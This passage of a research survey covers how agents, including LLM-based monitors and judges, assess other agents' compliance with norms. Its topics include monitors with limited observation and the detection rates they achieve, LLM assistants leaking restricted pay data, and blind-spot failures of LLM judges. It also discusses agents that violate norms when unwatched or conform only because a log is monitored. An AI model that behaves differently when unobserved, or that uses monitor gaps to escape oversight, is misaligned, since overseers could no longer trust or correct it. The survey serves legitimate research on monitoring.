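The penalties also have a weakness, which appeared in a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost. Neufeld first forbade eating either, then added an explicit permission to eat the blue one. The agent with the filter then ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties still avoided both, eating 0.018 blue and 0.017 orange ghosts per game. The verdicts it received were correct, but its description of the maze recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their colour, so it could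 not learn to treat the two differently. Once Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

### How much work the shortcut saves

Neufeld describes judging one action as much simpler than the supervisor's main function, because it means searching the conclusions for a single item. This is true of the last step, but the difference in total work is small in this system. The theorem prover receives the state and all the norms and outputs every conclusion it can draw, whether the supervisor uses one of them or all. Judging an action then takes one lookup, and building the permissible set takes one lookup per action. For a handful of moves in a maze, that is hardly any extra work.

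The prover also could not safely skip norms that do not mention the action. For example, to judge an agent that waited, the prover may have to derive an obligation to ask for clearance, because that obligation rules out waiting.

The shortcut saves more computation when each action needs its own calculation. Contrary-to-duty obligations are an example. They apply when the agent's action has just violated another norm, and Neufeld notes that the facts given to the prover would therefore have to include the action. The supervisor would then need to run the prover once to judge an action, but once for every available action to build the permissible set. The same applies to the waste-collecting robots, where a program has to work out the result of each move before it can apply the norms. The saving is even larger when an agent can do several things at once. If it can freely combine ten actions,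 there are 1,024 combinations to check for the permissible set, while the judging agent has to check only the combination it saw.

### When every option is forbidden

The permissible set can be empty. Suppose the robot with a neighbour directly to its east also has one robot two squares to its north and another two squares to its south. Moving east or west is prohibited as before. Moving north would bring it next to the northern robot and increase the overlap between their areas from three squares to six, which the third norm prohibits. Moving south is prohibited for the same reason. All four moves are therefore prohibited, and the robots in this example cannot stand still. Odelstad and Boman define the robot's choice as the best of its permissible moves, so under their definition it has no move to choose.

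An agent in this position must still act, so it needs to rank the forbidden options. The normative supervisor has a "lesser evil" component that scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and recommends those that violate the least. In the larger Pac-Man maze, the two ghosts sometimes trapped Pac-Man between them while they were edible, so it had to eat one. Neufeld thinks this explains why even the agent with the filter ate 0.002 blue and 0.041 orange ghosts per game. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on a different architecture, which resolves such dilemmas by weighing the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement.

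A judging agent does not need any of this to reach its verdict. The trapped robot violated a norm whichever way it went, so "violating" is correct. But the report would be more useful if it added that no conforming move was available, and the judging agent has to compute the whole set of permitted moves to find that out. Criado and Such point out that situations of this kind can reveal a fault in the norms, but can also be the judged agent's own doing. Their example is a driver who overtakes, which is allowed, and then can only complete the manoeuvre by exceeding the speed limit. To tell these cases apart, the judging agent has to look back to the last point at which the judged agent still had a permitted move that did not lead into the trap.

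### What is allowed and what the judging agent would have done

An agent that already has a procedure for choosing its own actions may be tempted to use it for judging others, by asking "is this what I would have done?". This is a stricter test than "is this allowed?". Odelstad and Boman's definitions show why. They distinguish the permissible set from the *choice set*, which contains only the permissible actions that the agent likes best:

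choice set = {*a* ∈ *P* : the agent prefers no other member of *P* to *a*}.

Suppose the robot with one neighbour can go north, where there is a lot of waste, or south, where there is little. Both moves are permissible, but only north is in the choice set. A judging robot that compared its colleague's move with its own choice would object to a move south, whose only fault is that it collects less waste. This error becomes more frequent as the permissible set grows. An agent that had twenty permissible actions but would choose only one of them would wrongly object to the other nineteen.

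The judging agent can still use the comparison as a quick test. If the observed action is one it would have chosen in the same situation, the action must be permissible, because the choice set lies inside *P*. The agent can then skip the check. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't show whether the action conforms, and the agent has to run the check. The quick test fails for an agent that ranks lesser evils, because when every option is forbidden, the action it would have chosen is itself a violation.

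Asking only what is allowed has a drawback too, because an agent can conform without being useful. Neufeld also tried a learning method that puts the norms strictly ahead of the score. In the larger maze, the agent trained this way stayed on its starting square, where it had no chance of eating a ghost. It complied with the norms at every step but did its job badly.

### One course of action among a million

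An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps can follow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences. A judging agent that has a trace of the sequence it followed needs to examine only those ten steps.

Permissible sequences are hard to find when norms and situations connect one step with another, so that what an agent does early on affects what it may do later. The large number of sequences does not by itself make them hard to find. If the only norm forbade going east, a program could describe all the permissible sequences as "any sequence without east" without listing them.

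Research on business processes has established how hard the problem then becomes. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2022), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, study models of an organisation's tasks, which may run in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Each way through the model produces a trace, which lists what is true after each task. An obligation has a requirement and, if it is conditional, a trigger and a deadline. The requirement of an *achievement* obligation, such as the logging duty, must hold at least once between trigger and deadline, while that of a *maintenance* obligation must hold the whole time.

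To judge one trace, a program finds every state that triggers an obligation and checks each state from there to the deadline. This takes polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Questions about the whole model concern all the traces it allows. A process is *fully compliant* if every possible trace complies, and *partially compliant* if at least one does. A firm that wants a guarantee before it puts a process into use needs full compliance. Partial compliance is closer to a planner's problem of finding an acceptable way through the process.

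The answers depend on whether there is one obligation or several, whether the obligations are conditional or always in force, and whether their terms are single facts ("cleared") or formulas that combine facts ("cleared, or public and not personal").

| Obligations | Does every trace comply? | Does at least one trace comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, single facts | Polynomial | Polynomial |
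| Several, always in force, single facts | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, single facts | Polynomial | Unknown in 2022 |
| Several, conditional, single facts | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any of these four, but with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

A problem is in the class NP if a program given the right example can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time, and in coNP if it can confirm a "no" answer this way. The complete problems are the hardest in each class, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class. In compliance checking, the example is a trace that breaks an obligation, which lets a program quickly confirm that the process is not fully compliant. Judging a single trace is therefore easy, but checking the whole process is hard because the program must find which trace to judge.

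The main proof in the 2022 paper shows where the difficulty comes from. Any formula of propositional logic can be turned into a process with one choice for each fact in the formula, where one branch makes the fact true and the other makes it false. The process has a single obligation, that the formula must hold throughout. Its traces cover every combination of true and false, so the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true in all circumstances. Testing formulas for this property is coNP-complete, so checking the process must be at least as hard. Twenty choices produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, while judging one trace would mean evaluating the formula in about twenty states.

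Full compliance is much easier to establish when obligations refer only to single facts. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a polynomial method for several conditional obligations. The method searches for a trace that would break one of them. It represents the process as a tree, evaluates the individual tasks, and combines the results on the way up to the root, so it never has to list the traces. It can also check the obligations one at a time, because a trace that breaks any of them refutes full compliance. Partial compliance can't be checked one obligation at a time, because a single trace has to satisfy all of them, and the best way to satisfy one may rule out another. This is why, in the second row of the table, checking whether every trace complies is polynomial, while checking whether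 at least one does is NP-complete.

All these results are for processes without loops, in which each task happens at most once. They don't cover an office agent that can send documents all day, because its sequences of actions can be arbitrarily long. A judging agent with a record of what that agent did yesterday is in a better position, because the record is finite even if the number of possible sequences is not.

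### When nobody saw the action

A judging agent may know that another agent acted without knowing what it did. It then has to reason about several actions at once. Let *C* be the set of actions consistent with everything it has observed, and let *P* again be the permissible set. There are three cases:

- If *C* lies entirely inside *P*, the agent conformed, whichever action it took.
- If *C* and *P* have no members in common, the agent committed a violation, whichever action it took.
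- If some members of *C* are in *P* and others are not, the verdict is undetermined.

The number of checks depends on how much the judging agent saw. If it observed the action, *C* has one member and one check is enough. If it observed nothing, *C* contains every action available to the other agent, and the judging agent has to check them all, just as it would to build the permissible set.

Criado and Such use this kind of reasoning to recover the two violations the monitor missed in their office-robot example. The robots *r1*, *r2* and *r3* start in offices *a*, *d* and *e*, and each makes one move per time step. In the first step the monitor sees only *r1*, which goes from *a* to *b*. In the second step it sees *r3* go from *a* to *b*.

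The second sighting shows what *r3* did in the first step. From *e* it could have gone to *a*, *d* or *f*, but it was next seen in *a*, so *C* contains only the move to *a*. When the step began, *r1* occupied office *a*. Whether a move violates the norm depends on the situation before the moves, so the verdict on *r3* is "violating" even though *r1* was just leaving.

The monitor knows nothing further about *r2*. From *d* it could have gone only to *a* or *e*. Both offices were occupied when the step began, so both moves were forbidden, and *r2* committed a violation even though the monitor can't tell which move it made. Criado and Such call this a *discovered* violation. In an *identified* violation, the monitor knows the action. If a corridor without a camera had also led from *d* to the empty office *f*, *C* would have included a permitted move and the verdict would have been undetermined.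 The same would be true if robots were allowed to stay where they were.

The monitor can correctly detect a violation but record the wrong action. In the example, it records that *r2* moved to *e*, when *r2* actually moved to *a*. Criado and Such suggest that where a presumption of innocence applies, the monitor should assume the agent broke the least important of the norms it might have broken.

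They tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, varying the share of corridors with cameras. The table gives the percentage of all violations that the monitors detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Using observed moves only | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
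| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 40% of the corridors, reasoning about unseen moves raised detection from 31% to 52%. Discovered violations matter most when there are few cameras, because the monitor can then rarely narrow *C* down to one move.

The monitor in this table considers each unseen robot separately. A more thorough version searches for every combination of the unseen robots' moves that fits the observations. The time this takes grows exponentially, so Criado and Such could run it only in small buildings. There, with cameras in 40% of the corridors, it detected 68% of violations, while the simpler version identified 67% and discovered another 5%. The thorough version did slightly worse overall because it counted only moves that appeared in every combination, so it would have missed the violation by *r2*, whose two possible moves were different but both forbidden.

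The thorough version detected more violations in a second set of simulations, which had several norms and actions that could take place only if other agents did certain things at the same time. In small scenarios where the monitors could observe 40% of actions, it detected 56% of violations and the simpler version detected 45%. In these simulations, knowing what one agent did often rules out possibilities for another, so a monitor that considers agents one by one ends up with a larger *C* than necessary. This leaves more verdicts undetermined, but it doesn't produce false accusations.

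The monitor can make false accusations if *C* is too small. The verdict on *r2* depends on the monitor knowing every way out of office *d*. If the building has a door missing from the monitor's map, *r2* may have gone through it into an empty office and done nothing wrong. Criado and Such assume that the monitor has a complete list of possible actions. This is plausible for robots in a corridor, but much less so for a language model agent that can write any message.

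The judging agent can also be unsure about *P*, because it may see an action without knowing the situation. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) examines how a monitor with a limited budget should choose what to observe. In the paper's example, residents of a smart home may not raise or lower the thermostat, and may not open a window while the air conditioner is on. A window sensor costs 1, a sensor for the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, and the budget is 5. A resident turns on the air conditioner, raises the temperature and then opens the window, committing two violations.

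The cheap sensor detects neither violation. It registers the open window, so *C* has just one member, but it doesn't show whether the air conditioner was on, so the monitor cannot determine whether opening the window was permitted. The expensive sensor detects the temperature change but misses the open window. Detecting both violations requires both sensors, which together cost 6.

Finding the best set of sensors for a given budget is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above. Criado's monitor uses a faster method that adds one sensor at a time. It builds one set by choosing the sensors that help observe the most actions and conditions in the norms, builds another by choosing those that help observe the most per unit of cost, and keeps the better set. In small simulations, the monitor detected 89% as many violations and fulfilments with this method as with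 the best possible set. Criado also proves that the monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, if its observations are accurate and it is given the correct initial state. When it lacks the information to decide, it returns "unknown".

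## Whose facts, beliefs and norms does the verdict depend on?

Two agents can judge the same action by the same steps and still reach opposite verdicts, because they hold different beliefs about the situation or apply different norms. A judging agent that knows something about the beliefs and norms of the agent it is judging therefore has to decide whether to use those or its own. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a model in which the judging agent can make this choice separately for each input. Because the paper is about ethics rather than office rules, the model also includes values, desires and principles for weighing them.

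### One process for choosing and judging

An agent in this model goes through four stages:

1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the current state of the world, and desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions are feasible given its beliefs and which would satisfy a desire.
3. *Goodness.* It applies its *theory of the good*, which has two parts. Value supports state which actions promote which values, for example that giving to a poor agent promotes generosity. Moral rules label actions or values as, say, moral or immoral in a given situation. The result is the set of moral actions, *A*ₘ.
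4. *Rightness.* It applies its *theory of the right*, which consists of ethical principles and a ranking of them. The result is the set of rightful actions, *A*ᵣ.

Goodness and rightness are separate stages because an immoral action can still be acceptable. If a starving orphan steals an apple, the theft may break a moral rule but still be rightful once the agent weighs the rule against the orphan's need.

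Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last stage with a case adapted from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. Agent A is hiding in agent B's house from agent C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B too unless B reveals where A is. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants no trouble with C. B knows three principles:

- P1: do whatever is possible and has the support of at least one moral rule or desire.
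- P2: avoid whatever a moral rule forbids.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, an action with a bad side effect is acceptable if the action is not bad in itself, the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good effect, and the reason for accepting it is serious enough.

| B's options | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
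| Lie | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

B ranks P3 above P2 and P2 above P1. Lying fails P3. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy it, so P2 breaks the tie and refusing is the rightful action. Without the tie-break, both actions would be in *A*ᵣ and B would face a dilemma.

When the agent chooses for itself, it performs an action from *A*ᵣ. When it judges another agent, it runs the same four stages and checks whether the observed action is in *A*ₘ and whether it is in *A*ᵣ. The action can be moral, rightful, both or neither.

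### Blind, partially informed and fully informed judgement

Cointe and colleagues distinguish three grades of judgement by how much the judging agent knows about the judged agent. In a blind judgement, the judging agent knows only the other agent's behaviour and supplies everything else in the process itself. It may have to judge this way when, for example, the other agent cannot or does not want to communicate. In a partially informed judgement, it uses what it has learned about the other agent, by observation or communication, in place of its own equivalent. In a fully informed judgement, it replaces everything of its own in the process with the other agent's equivalent.

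| Judgement | Beliefs, desires and available actions | Theory of the good | Theory of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Judging agent's | Judging agent's | Judging agent's |
| Partial: situation | Judged agent's | Judging agent's | Judging agent's |
| Partial: theory of the good | Either, but the judged agent's actions | Judged agent's | Judging agent's |
| Partial: theory of the right | Either | Either | Judged agent's |
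| Full | Judged agent's | Judged agent's | Judged agent's |

Substituting the situation lets the judging agent put itself in the other's position while keeping its own moral views. Substituting the theory of the good lets it judge an agent with different duties, such as a physician bound by a code of medical ethics. The judging agent then also needs the physician's list of actions, because moral rules can refer to actions it cannot perform itself. Substituting the theory of the right shows whether the two agents' principles lead to the same rightful actions in a given case. An agent can also use this to estimate how another agent would judge it.

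Each substitution changes what the verdict is about, so more information does not simply make it more accurate. An agent that chooses its actions by this process and makes no mistakes always picks from its own *A*ᵣ, so a fully informed judgement will find its action rightful, however repugnant its convictions are. An unfavourable verdict can only mean that the judged agent departed from its convictions or that the judging agent has the wrong information about them. The model does not cover how the judging agent obtains this information, and it assumes that all agents share one vocabulary of values.

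### Robin Hood judges Little John

Cointe and colleagues implemented the model as an answer set program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent and that Peter is rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. One of his moral rules is that generosity to the poor is moral.

He also has six ranked principles, which Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) explain in plain words in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*. His first choice is the perfect act, which is possible, desired and moral and has no immoral consequences. His second choice is an act that is possible and moral but not desired, and his third is an act that is possible and desired but need not be moral. Neither of these may have immoral consequences.

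No action is perfect, because Robin has no desire to give anything away. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second principle. Courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter satisfy only the third, so giving to Paul is Robin's only rightful action.

The program then receives the fact that Little John gave to Peter. Giving to Peter is not Robin's rightful action, so the blind verdict is "unethical". In the next run, Cointe and colleagues replace Robin's beliefs with those of Little John, who thinks that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Giving to Peter is now the rightful action, and the verdict changes to "ethical", although Robin's moral rules and principles have not changed.

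The programmers wrote both sets of beliefs by hand, so neither run shows whether Peter is actually poor. The second verdict would be the same even if Little John had never looked into Peter's finances.

The verdict also depends on an unusually strict test. The program compares Little John's action with Robin's own best option rather than checking whether the action is allowed. The published results list eleven possible actions for Robin, and all of them satisfy a principle that excludes immoral consequences, so none is immoral by his rules, including a gift to a rich Peter. Yet he would call another agent unethical for doing any of them except giving to Paul, even for stealing from Prince John, which he wants to do himself.

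Paul fares worst because Robin's blind verdict on him is always "unethical". In this program a poor agent cannot give, and no agent can give to itself, so Paul can never perform the one action that Robin would call ethical.

The program already derives which actions are immoral, such as taxing Paul. If it tested the observed action against these immoral actions instead, Little John's gift would conform under both sets of beliefs, so the change of verdict in the published example comes partly from the test the program uses. Beliefs would still matter for other actions. For example, if Robin had a rule against stealing from the poor and Little John stole from Peter, the theft would conform to the rule under Robin's beliefs but violate it under Little John's.

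### When the judging agent knows more

Robin and Little John simply disagree about Peter, but in many organisations the judging agent can see records that the judged agent could not. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an AI assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder holds three files with harmless names, and the assistant shares all three. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay that only human resources and management may see. Human resources had put it there temporarily, and nothing the assistant could read showed the restriction.

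Wu and Gong call an action a *policy-invisible violation* if it breaks a rule even though the user asked for it, it makes sense given the conversation, and the assistant's tools returned no policy information. They wrote 120 test cases, 60 risky and 60 safe controls. In some, whether the action breaks a rule depends on the whole session rather than on one file. For example, the assistant reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then sends a summary of both to an outside partner. The assistant is allowed to read both documents but not to send the combination.

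Five language models worked through the cases, and people reviewed all 600 traces. Each model committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, and in 2 to 8 of the 60 safe ones. Wu and Gong say that instructing the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions probably raised these numbers.

These models lacked the rules as well as the facts. In a second condition, they received the organisation's general rules but still could not see which files or people the rules applied to. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122, ranging from 15 in 60 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 in 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. An agent that knows pay information is sensitive can sometimes guess from a file's contents that the file is restricted, but it has no such clue when a lawyer's engagement has expired.

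Wu and Gong then compared two programs that judged the traces. One looked for suspicious content, such as sums of money or the word "salary". The other, Sentinel, also had a database of the hidden facts, including each document's permitted audience and each contact's status. For every action, Sentinel worked out what would change, applied the change to a copy of the database and checked whether the result broke any of seven conditions. It could then allow the action, block it or ask for clarification.

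| Checker | Accuracy | Violations found, of 304 | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content only | 68.8% | 122 | 5 |
| Sentinel, with the hidden facts | 93.0% | 267 | 5 |

The hidden facts more than doubled the number of violations found without adding false accusations. However, the content checker is a simple baseline, and commercial products are more sophisticated. Sentinel also had a complete database, because Wu and Gong built it together with the cases. When they deleted entries at random, the share of violations that Sentinel detected fell roughly in proportion. On one measure, Sentinel found every violation with the full database but only 51.6% on average with half the entries. Removing the labels that mark how widely information may circulate, such as "internal" or "external", reduced the share found to 40%.

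A judging agent may also be unaware that a fact is missing. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a component that reads the record of a finished office task and looks for policy-relevant changes that may be missing from it. The component can only propose a hypothesis, which something else has to verify.

A language model judge's verdict also depends on which facts it can see. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, call a judge "blind" if it cannot see the material that an answer had to respect. Cointe and colleagues use the word differently. In one of Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's examples, an assistant had three passages about building costs and answered that the cost of adding a second floor could not be determined. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate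 runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a larger set of such errors. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so every judge did better with the source material than any judge did without it.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the inputs separately. Showing the source material accounted for the whole increase in errors found, while stating the answer's requirements reduced false alarms the most. A plausible but incorrect document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An agent that can only guess at another agent's situation may therefore judge better without the guess.

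### The facts or the agent's beliefs

The assistant that shared the pay guidance broke the rule, but on the information it had, sharing the folder was permissible. An action can also conform to a norm on the facts but not on the information the agent had. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses puzzles by the philosopher John Horty in which one agent hides a coin and another may bet on which side is up. In one version, a correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and refraining also wins €10. Suppose the norm is to get the best payoff, the coin shows heads, and the agent bets on heads. On the facts, the agent did nothing wrong, since it could not have won more, but given what it knew, it should have refrained, because that guaranteed the same amount.

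Their logic has a separate "ought" for each case. What an agent *objectively* ought to do depends on which actions are best in the actual situation. What it *subjectively* ought to do depends on how its actions compare in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. The logic rules out an action if another does at least as well in all of these situations and better in at least one. The agent subjectively ought to do whatever the remaining actions have in common. In the example, only refraining remains. If refraining paid €5 instead, the logic would not rule out any action. The agent would be free to bet or refrain, although objectively it ought to bet on heads.

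A judging agent can apply the subjective test only if it can reconstruct what the other agent knew. *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, offers a way to do this when a full trace exists. The *global history* contains every event, while an agent's *local history* contains only the events it observed. The agent knows whatever is true in all the global histories that fit its local one. A judging agent could therefore remove the events the other agent did not observe from the trace and work out what follows from the rest.

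In their main example, a physician named Uma has no obligation to treat her neighbour Sam until his daughter tells her he is ill. Later work, such as Grossi et al. (2021), develops a logic for how obligations change when someone learns a fact this way.

A verdict based on the facts is the right one for dealing with the consequences. David Liu can read the pay guidance whatever the assistant believed, so the firm needs to withdraw the file. This verdict also doesn't require access to the judged agent's mind. A verdict based on the agent's beliefs is better for finding the fault. If the action violated a norm given the facts but conformed given the agent's beliefs, the firm should correct the information the agent receives. If it violated the norm either way, the problem lies in the agent's norms or in how it applies them.

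A belief-based verdict is also closer to what people usually mean by "wrong". *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of moral psychology, describes an experiment about Jenny, who welds metal in a sculpture class and may burn her partner. People's ratings of how wrong she was depended on what she believed and wanted, and hardly at all on whether her partner was burned. But Gaboriaud and colleagues cite research in which people judged immoral acts to be morally worse when harm followed. Whether ignorance also excuses the agent is a separate question.

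Judging by beliefs alone would reward ignorance, because an agent that never checks whether documents have clearance could never knowingly send an uncleared one. Pacuit and colleagues address this problem with the example of a hospital patient who has a heart attack. Unlike Uma, the hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it has a duty to know its patients' condition at all times. Judging by beliefs therefore works only if there are also norms about what an agent must find out. The assistant in David Liu's case might have violated such a norm by not asking, but its tools would not have revealed the restriction.

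Judging by the facts also has a drawback, which the philosophers Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) illustrate in *Ifs and Oughts* with a well-known case. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer who does not know which can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and if the rescuer blocks neither, one miner dies. The rescuer should block neither, although this is certain not to be the best action given all the facts. If the norm requires the action that saves the most lives, someone who judges by the facts would condemn this choice and favour a guess that risks all ten lives.

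Suppose an adviser knows the miners are in shaft A and says the rescuer ought to block it. This is plainly good advice, so before the action, the better-informed agent should judge by what it knows. It may even have a duty to speak up. In another example from Pacuit and colleagues, Uma is about to inject a patient with a drug, and a nurse knows the patient is allergic to it. The nurse has to tell Uma, which is more useful than reporting a violation afterwards.

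Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the view that "ought" has one sense for the facts and another for the agent's beliefs, as in the logic of the coin puzzles. They argue that the adviser disagrees with the rescuer, whereas on the two-sense view they are talking about different things. Two senses would also be too few. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine another adviser who does not know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. This adviser can see that if the rescuer blocks shaft A, exactly one miner will die wherever the miners are, while each of the other options risks all ten lives. The advice to block A is sound, but it is not based on all the facts or on what the rescuer knows.

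A judging agent is nearly always in the second adviser's position. It may know more than the judged agent, but it does not know everything, so "judging by the facts" in practice means judging by the best information it has. It should therefore record the facts it relied on, so that anyone who finds one to be false can reopen the verdict.

### The judging agent's norms or the judged agent's

Philosophers similarly debate whose standards moral judgements depend on. Gowans (2020), in *Moral Relativism*, distinguishes *appraiser relativism*, which ties moral judgements to the standards of the person judging, from *agent relativism*, which ties them to the standards of the person judged. Harman, in *What is Moral Relativism?*, separates the claim that different people are subject to different moral demands from the claim that moral judgements implicitly refer to someone's standards. A judging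 agent can accept the second claim without the first. It can report that an action violated the judge's norms without claiming that those norms were binding on the agent it judged.

The judging agent needs its own norms to decide what it is willing to take part in. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work with others that may have different ethical preferences, or none. The judging agent also always has access to its own norms, and the other agent cannot escape an unfavourable verdict by adopting laxer ones. But an agent that judges by its own norms may hold the other agent to rules that the other agent never received. Repeated verdicts of this kind could unfairly reduce the judging agent's trust in a well-behaved colleague.

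Judging another agent by its own norms helps whoever maintains that agent, because it reveals departures from the norms the agent is supposed to follow. It does not protect others from an agent with bad norms, and an agent with no norms could never commit a violation by this standard.

The norms can also come from the duties of the judged agent's role. Cointe and colleagues treat a medical code as part of the judged physician's own theory of the good, which works if the physician accepts the code. But the code also applies to a physician who privately rejects it, so the judging agent should take the norms from the code rather than from the physician's convictions. Such codes are usually public, so the judging agent only needs to know the other agent's role. Role duties are therefore a suitable basis for holding agents to account when their convictions differ.

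Beliefs and norms can also interact. Suppose an office agent sends an uncleared document to an outsider, Vale. It believes that Vale is an auditor, and it holds the firm's rule that auditors may receive documents without clearance. The judging agent never received that rule, but it knows that Vale's contract ended last week.

| | By the judging agent's norms | By the judged agent's norms |
|---|---|---|
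| With the judging agent's information | Violating | Violating |
| With the judged agent's information | Violating | Conforming |

If the judging agent uses its colleague's beliefs but its own norms, the verdict is still "violating", because its norms make no exception for auditors. If it uses the colleague's norms but its own beliefs, the verdict stays the same, because it correctly believes that Vale is no longer an auditor. An agent that tried these substitutions one at a time could wrongly conclude that the colleague had ignored its own rules. The judging agent has to make both substitutions together to find that the colleague applied the firm's rule correctly to an outdated list of auditors. The firm then has to update the colleague's list and send the judging agent the missing rule.

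## What does a verdict reveal about the judged agent?

A verdict depends only on the behaviour, the situation and the norms, so two agents that do the same thing in the same situation get the same verdict under the same norms, even if their reasons differ. Suppose an outsider asks two office agents for an uncleared document, and both refuse. One refuses because the norms forbid sending it. The other would send it if it could do so unnoticed, but it knows that the judging agent reads the mail log every evening. Both are judged "conforming", and nobody can tell from the verdict why either agent refused.

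There are partial exceptions. A norm can mention a state of mind, as in a ban on *knowingly* sending documents, and a judging agent can use the judged agent's beliefs instead of its own. Even then, the verdict reflects only the beliefs or intentions that the check refers to, and the two agents above would still look alike.

A verdict establishes only whether an action broke certain norms. To infer whether the judged agent will act the same way tomorrow, or when nobody is looking, the judging agent also needs to know how different kinds of agent tend to behave in that situation.

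### Why agents violate norms

Violations also have different reasons behind them. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, separate unintended violations, in which the agent did not know that a norm applied, from disobedience, which they define as intentional violation. They distinguish four types of disobedience:

- *Direct violation.* A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner. It expects that nobody will notice, or that the time saved is worth the fine.
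- *Justified exception.* A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. Similarly, a robot guide dog backs away from a crossing, against its owner's command, because a car is running the red light. These agents would do the same whether or not anyone was watching, and they expect no sanction.
- *Civil disobedience.* Activists post images of female nipples on a platform that bans them as explicit content, because the ban also affects pictures of breastfeeding and videos about checking for breast cancer. They want people to see the violation, and they accept the sanction in the hope of changing the rule.
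- *Trolling.* A car always drives above the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know that they can afford the fines.

A speed camera would return "violating" for both taxis and the rich owner's car, but each type of violation calls for a different remedy. Direct violations suggest that monitoring is too weak, and civil disobedience suggests that the norm may need to change. Trolling suggests that the sanction is the wrong one, since a fixed fine does not deter someone who enjoys paying it. Unintended violations suggest that nobody told the agents about the norm. If the firm mistook an uninformed office agent for a sly one, it would add monitoring when it only needed to send out the rule.

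The types also differ in how the agent can account for its action. In Slavkovik and colleagues' terms, an *excuse* shows that obeying was outside the agent's control. A *justification* gives a reason not to sanction the agent for a violation it chose to commit. An *explanation*, which is what civil disobedients offer, makes clear how the violation came about without asking for leniency.

Earlier work that they cite divides excuses into five kinds. An office agent that sent an uncleared document to an outsider could plead that

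- it did not know about the ban (knowledge);
- it was unable to stop the mail program from sending the file (power);
- a contract obliged it to send the file (conflicting norms);
- it did not think that the recipient counted as an outsider (interpretation);
- all the other agents do it (custom).

Only some of these pleas fit the definition of an excuse. The agent with the contract knew what it was doing and could have obeyed the ban, so its plea looks more like a justification. The plea of custom does not show that obeying was beyond the agent's control either.

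### Detecting a violation and assessing it

Slavkovik and colleagues propose detecting violations separately from assessing them. Their system first runs an ordinary norm check without considering the agent's reasons. It examines the agent's argument only if the check finds a violation, and then classifies the violation and chooses a response.

One set of rules determines what counts as a violation, and another determines what happens afterwards. The taxi with the sick passenger therefore has a violation on its record, with the sanction waived. In Neufeld's treatment of the parent who speeds to hospital, by contrast, the emergency rule takes priority and the check finds no violation. The waiver preserves more information, because if the same norm produces two hundred waived violations in a year, whoever maintains it can see that it needs an exception.

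The system classifies a violation by going through these cases in order:

1. If it accepts the agent's justification and its policy allows a waiver, the violation is a justified exception.
2. If it accepts an excuse, the violation is unintended.
3. If the agent announced the violation, presented it as a protest, gave an acceptable explanation and is ready to take the sanction, it is civil disobedience.
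4. If the agent announced the violation, offers no reason, shows signs such as boasting and seems to want the sanction, it is trolling.
5. Anything else is a direct violation.

The last rule is weak because it puts an agent that sends a document by accident and cannot explain itself in a class that Slavkovik and colleagues define as intentional. Their procedure first looks for missing information, and later evidence can change the classification. But when the search finds nothing, "violating, reason unknown" would describe the case more accurately than "direct violation". The second rule can produce the opposite error by labelling a knowing violation "unintended". A robot whose every option was forbidden has an excellent excuse, but it may have known exactly which norm it was breaking.

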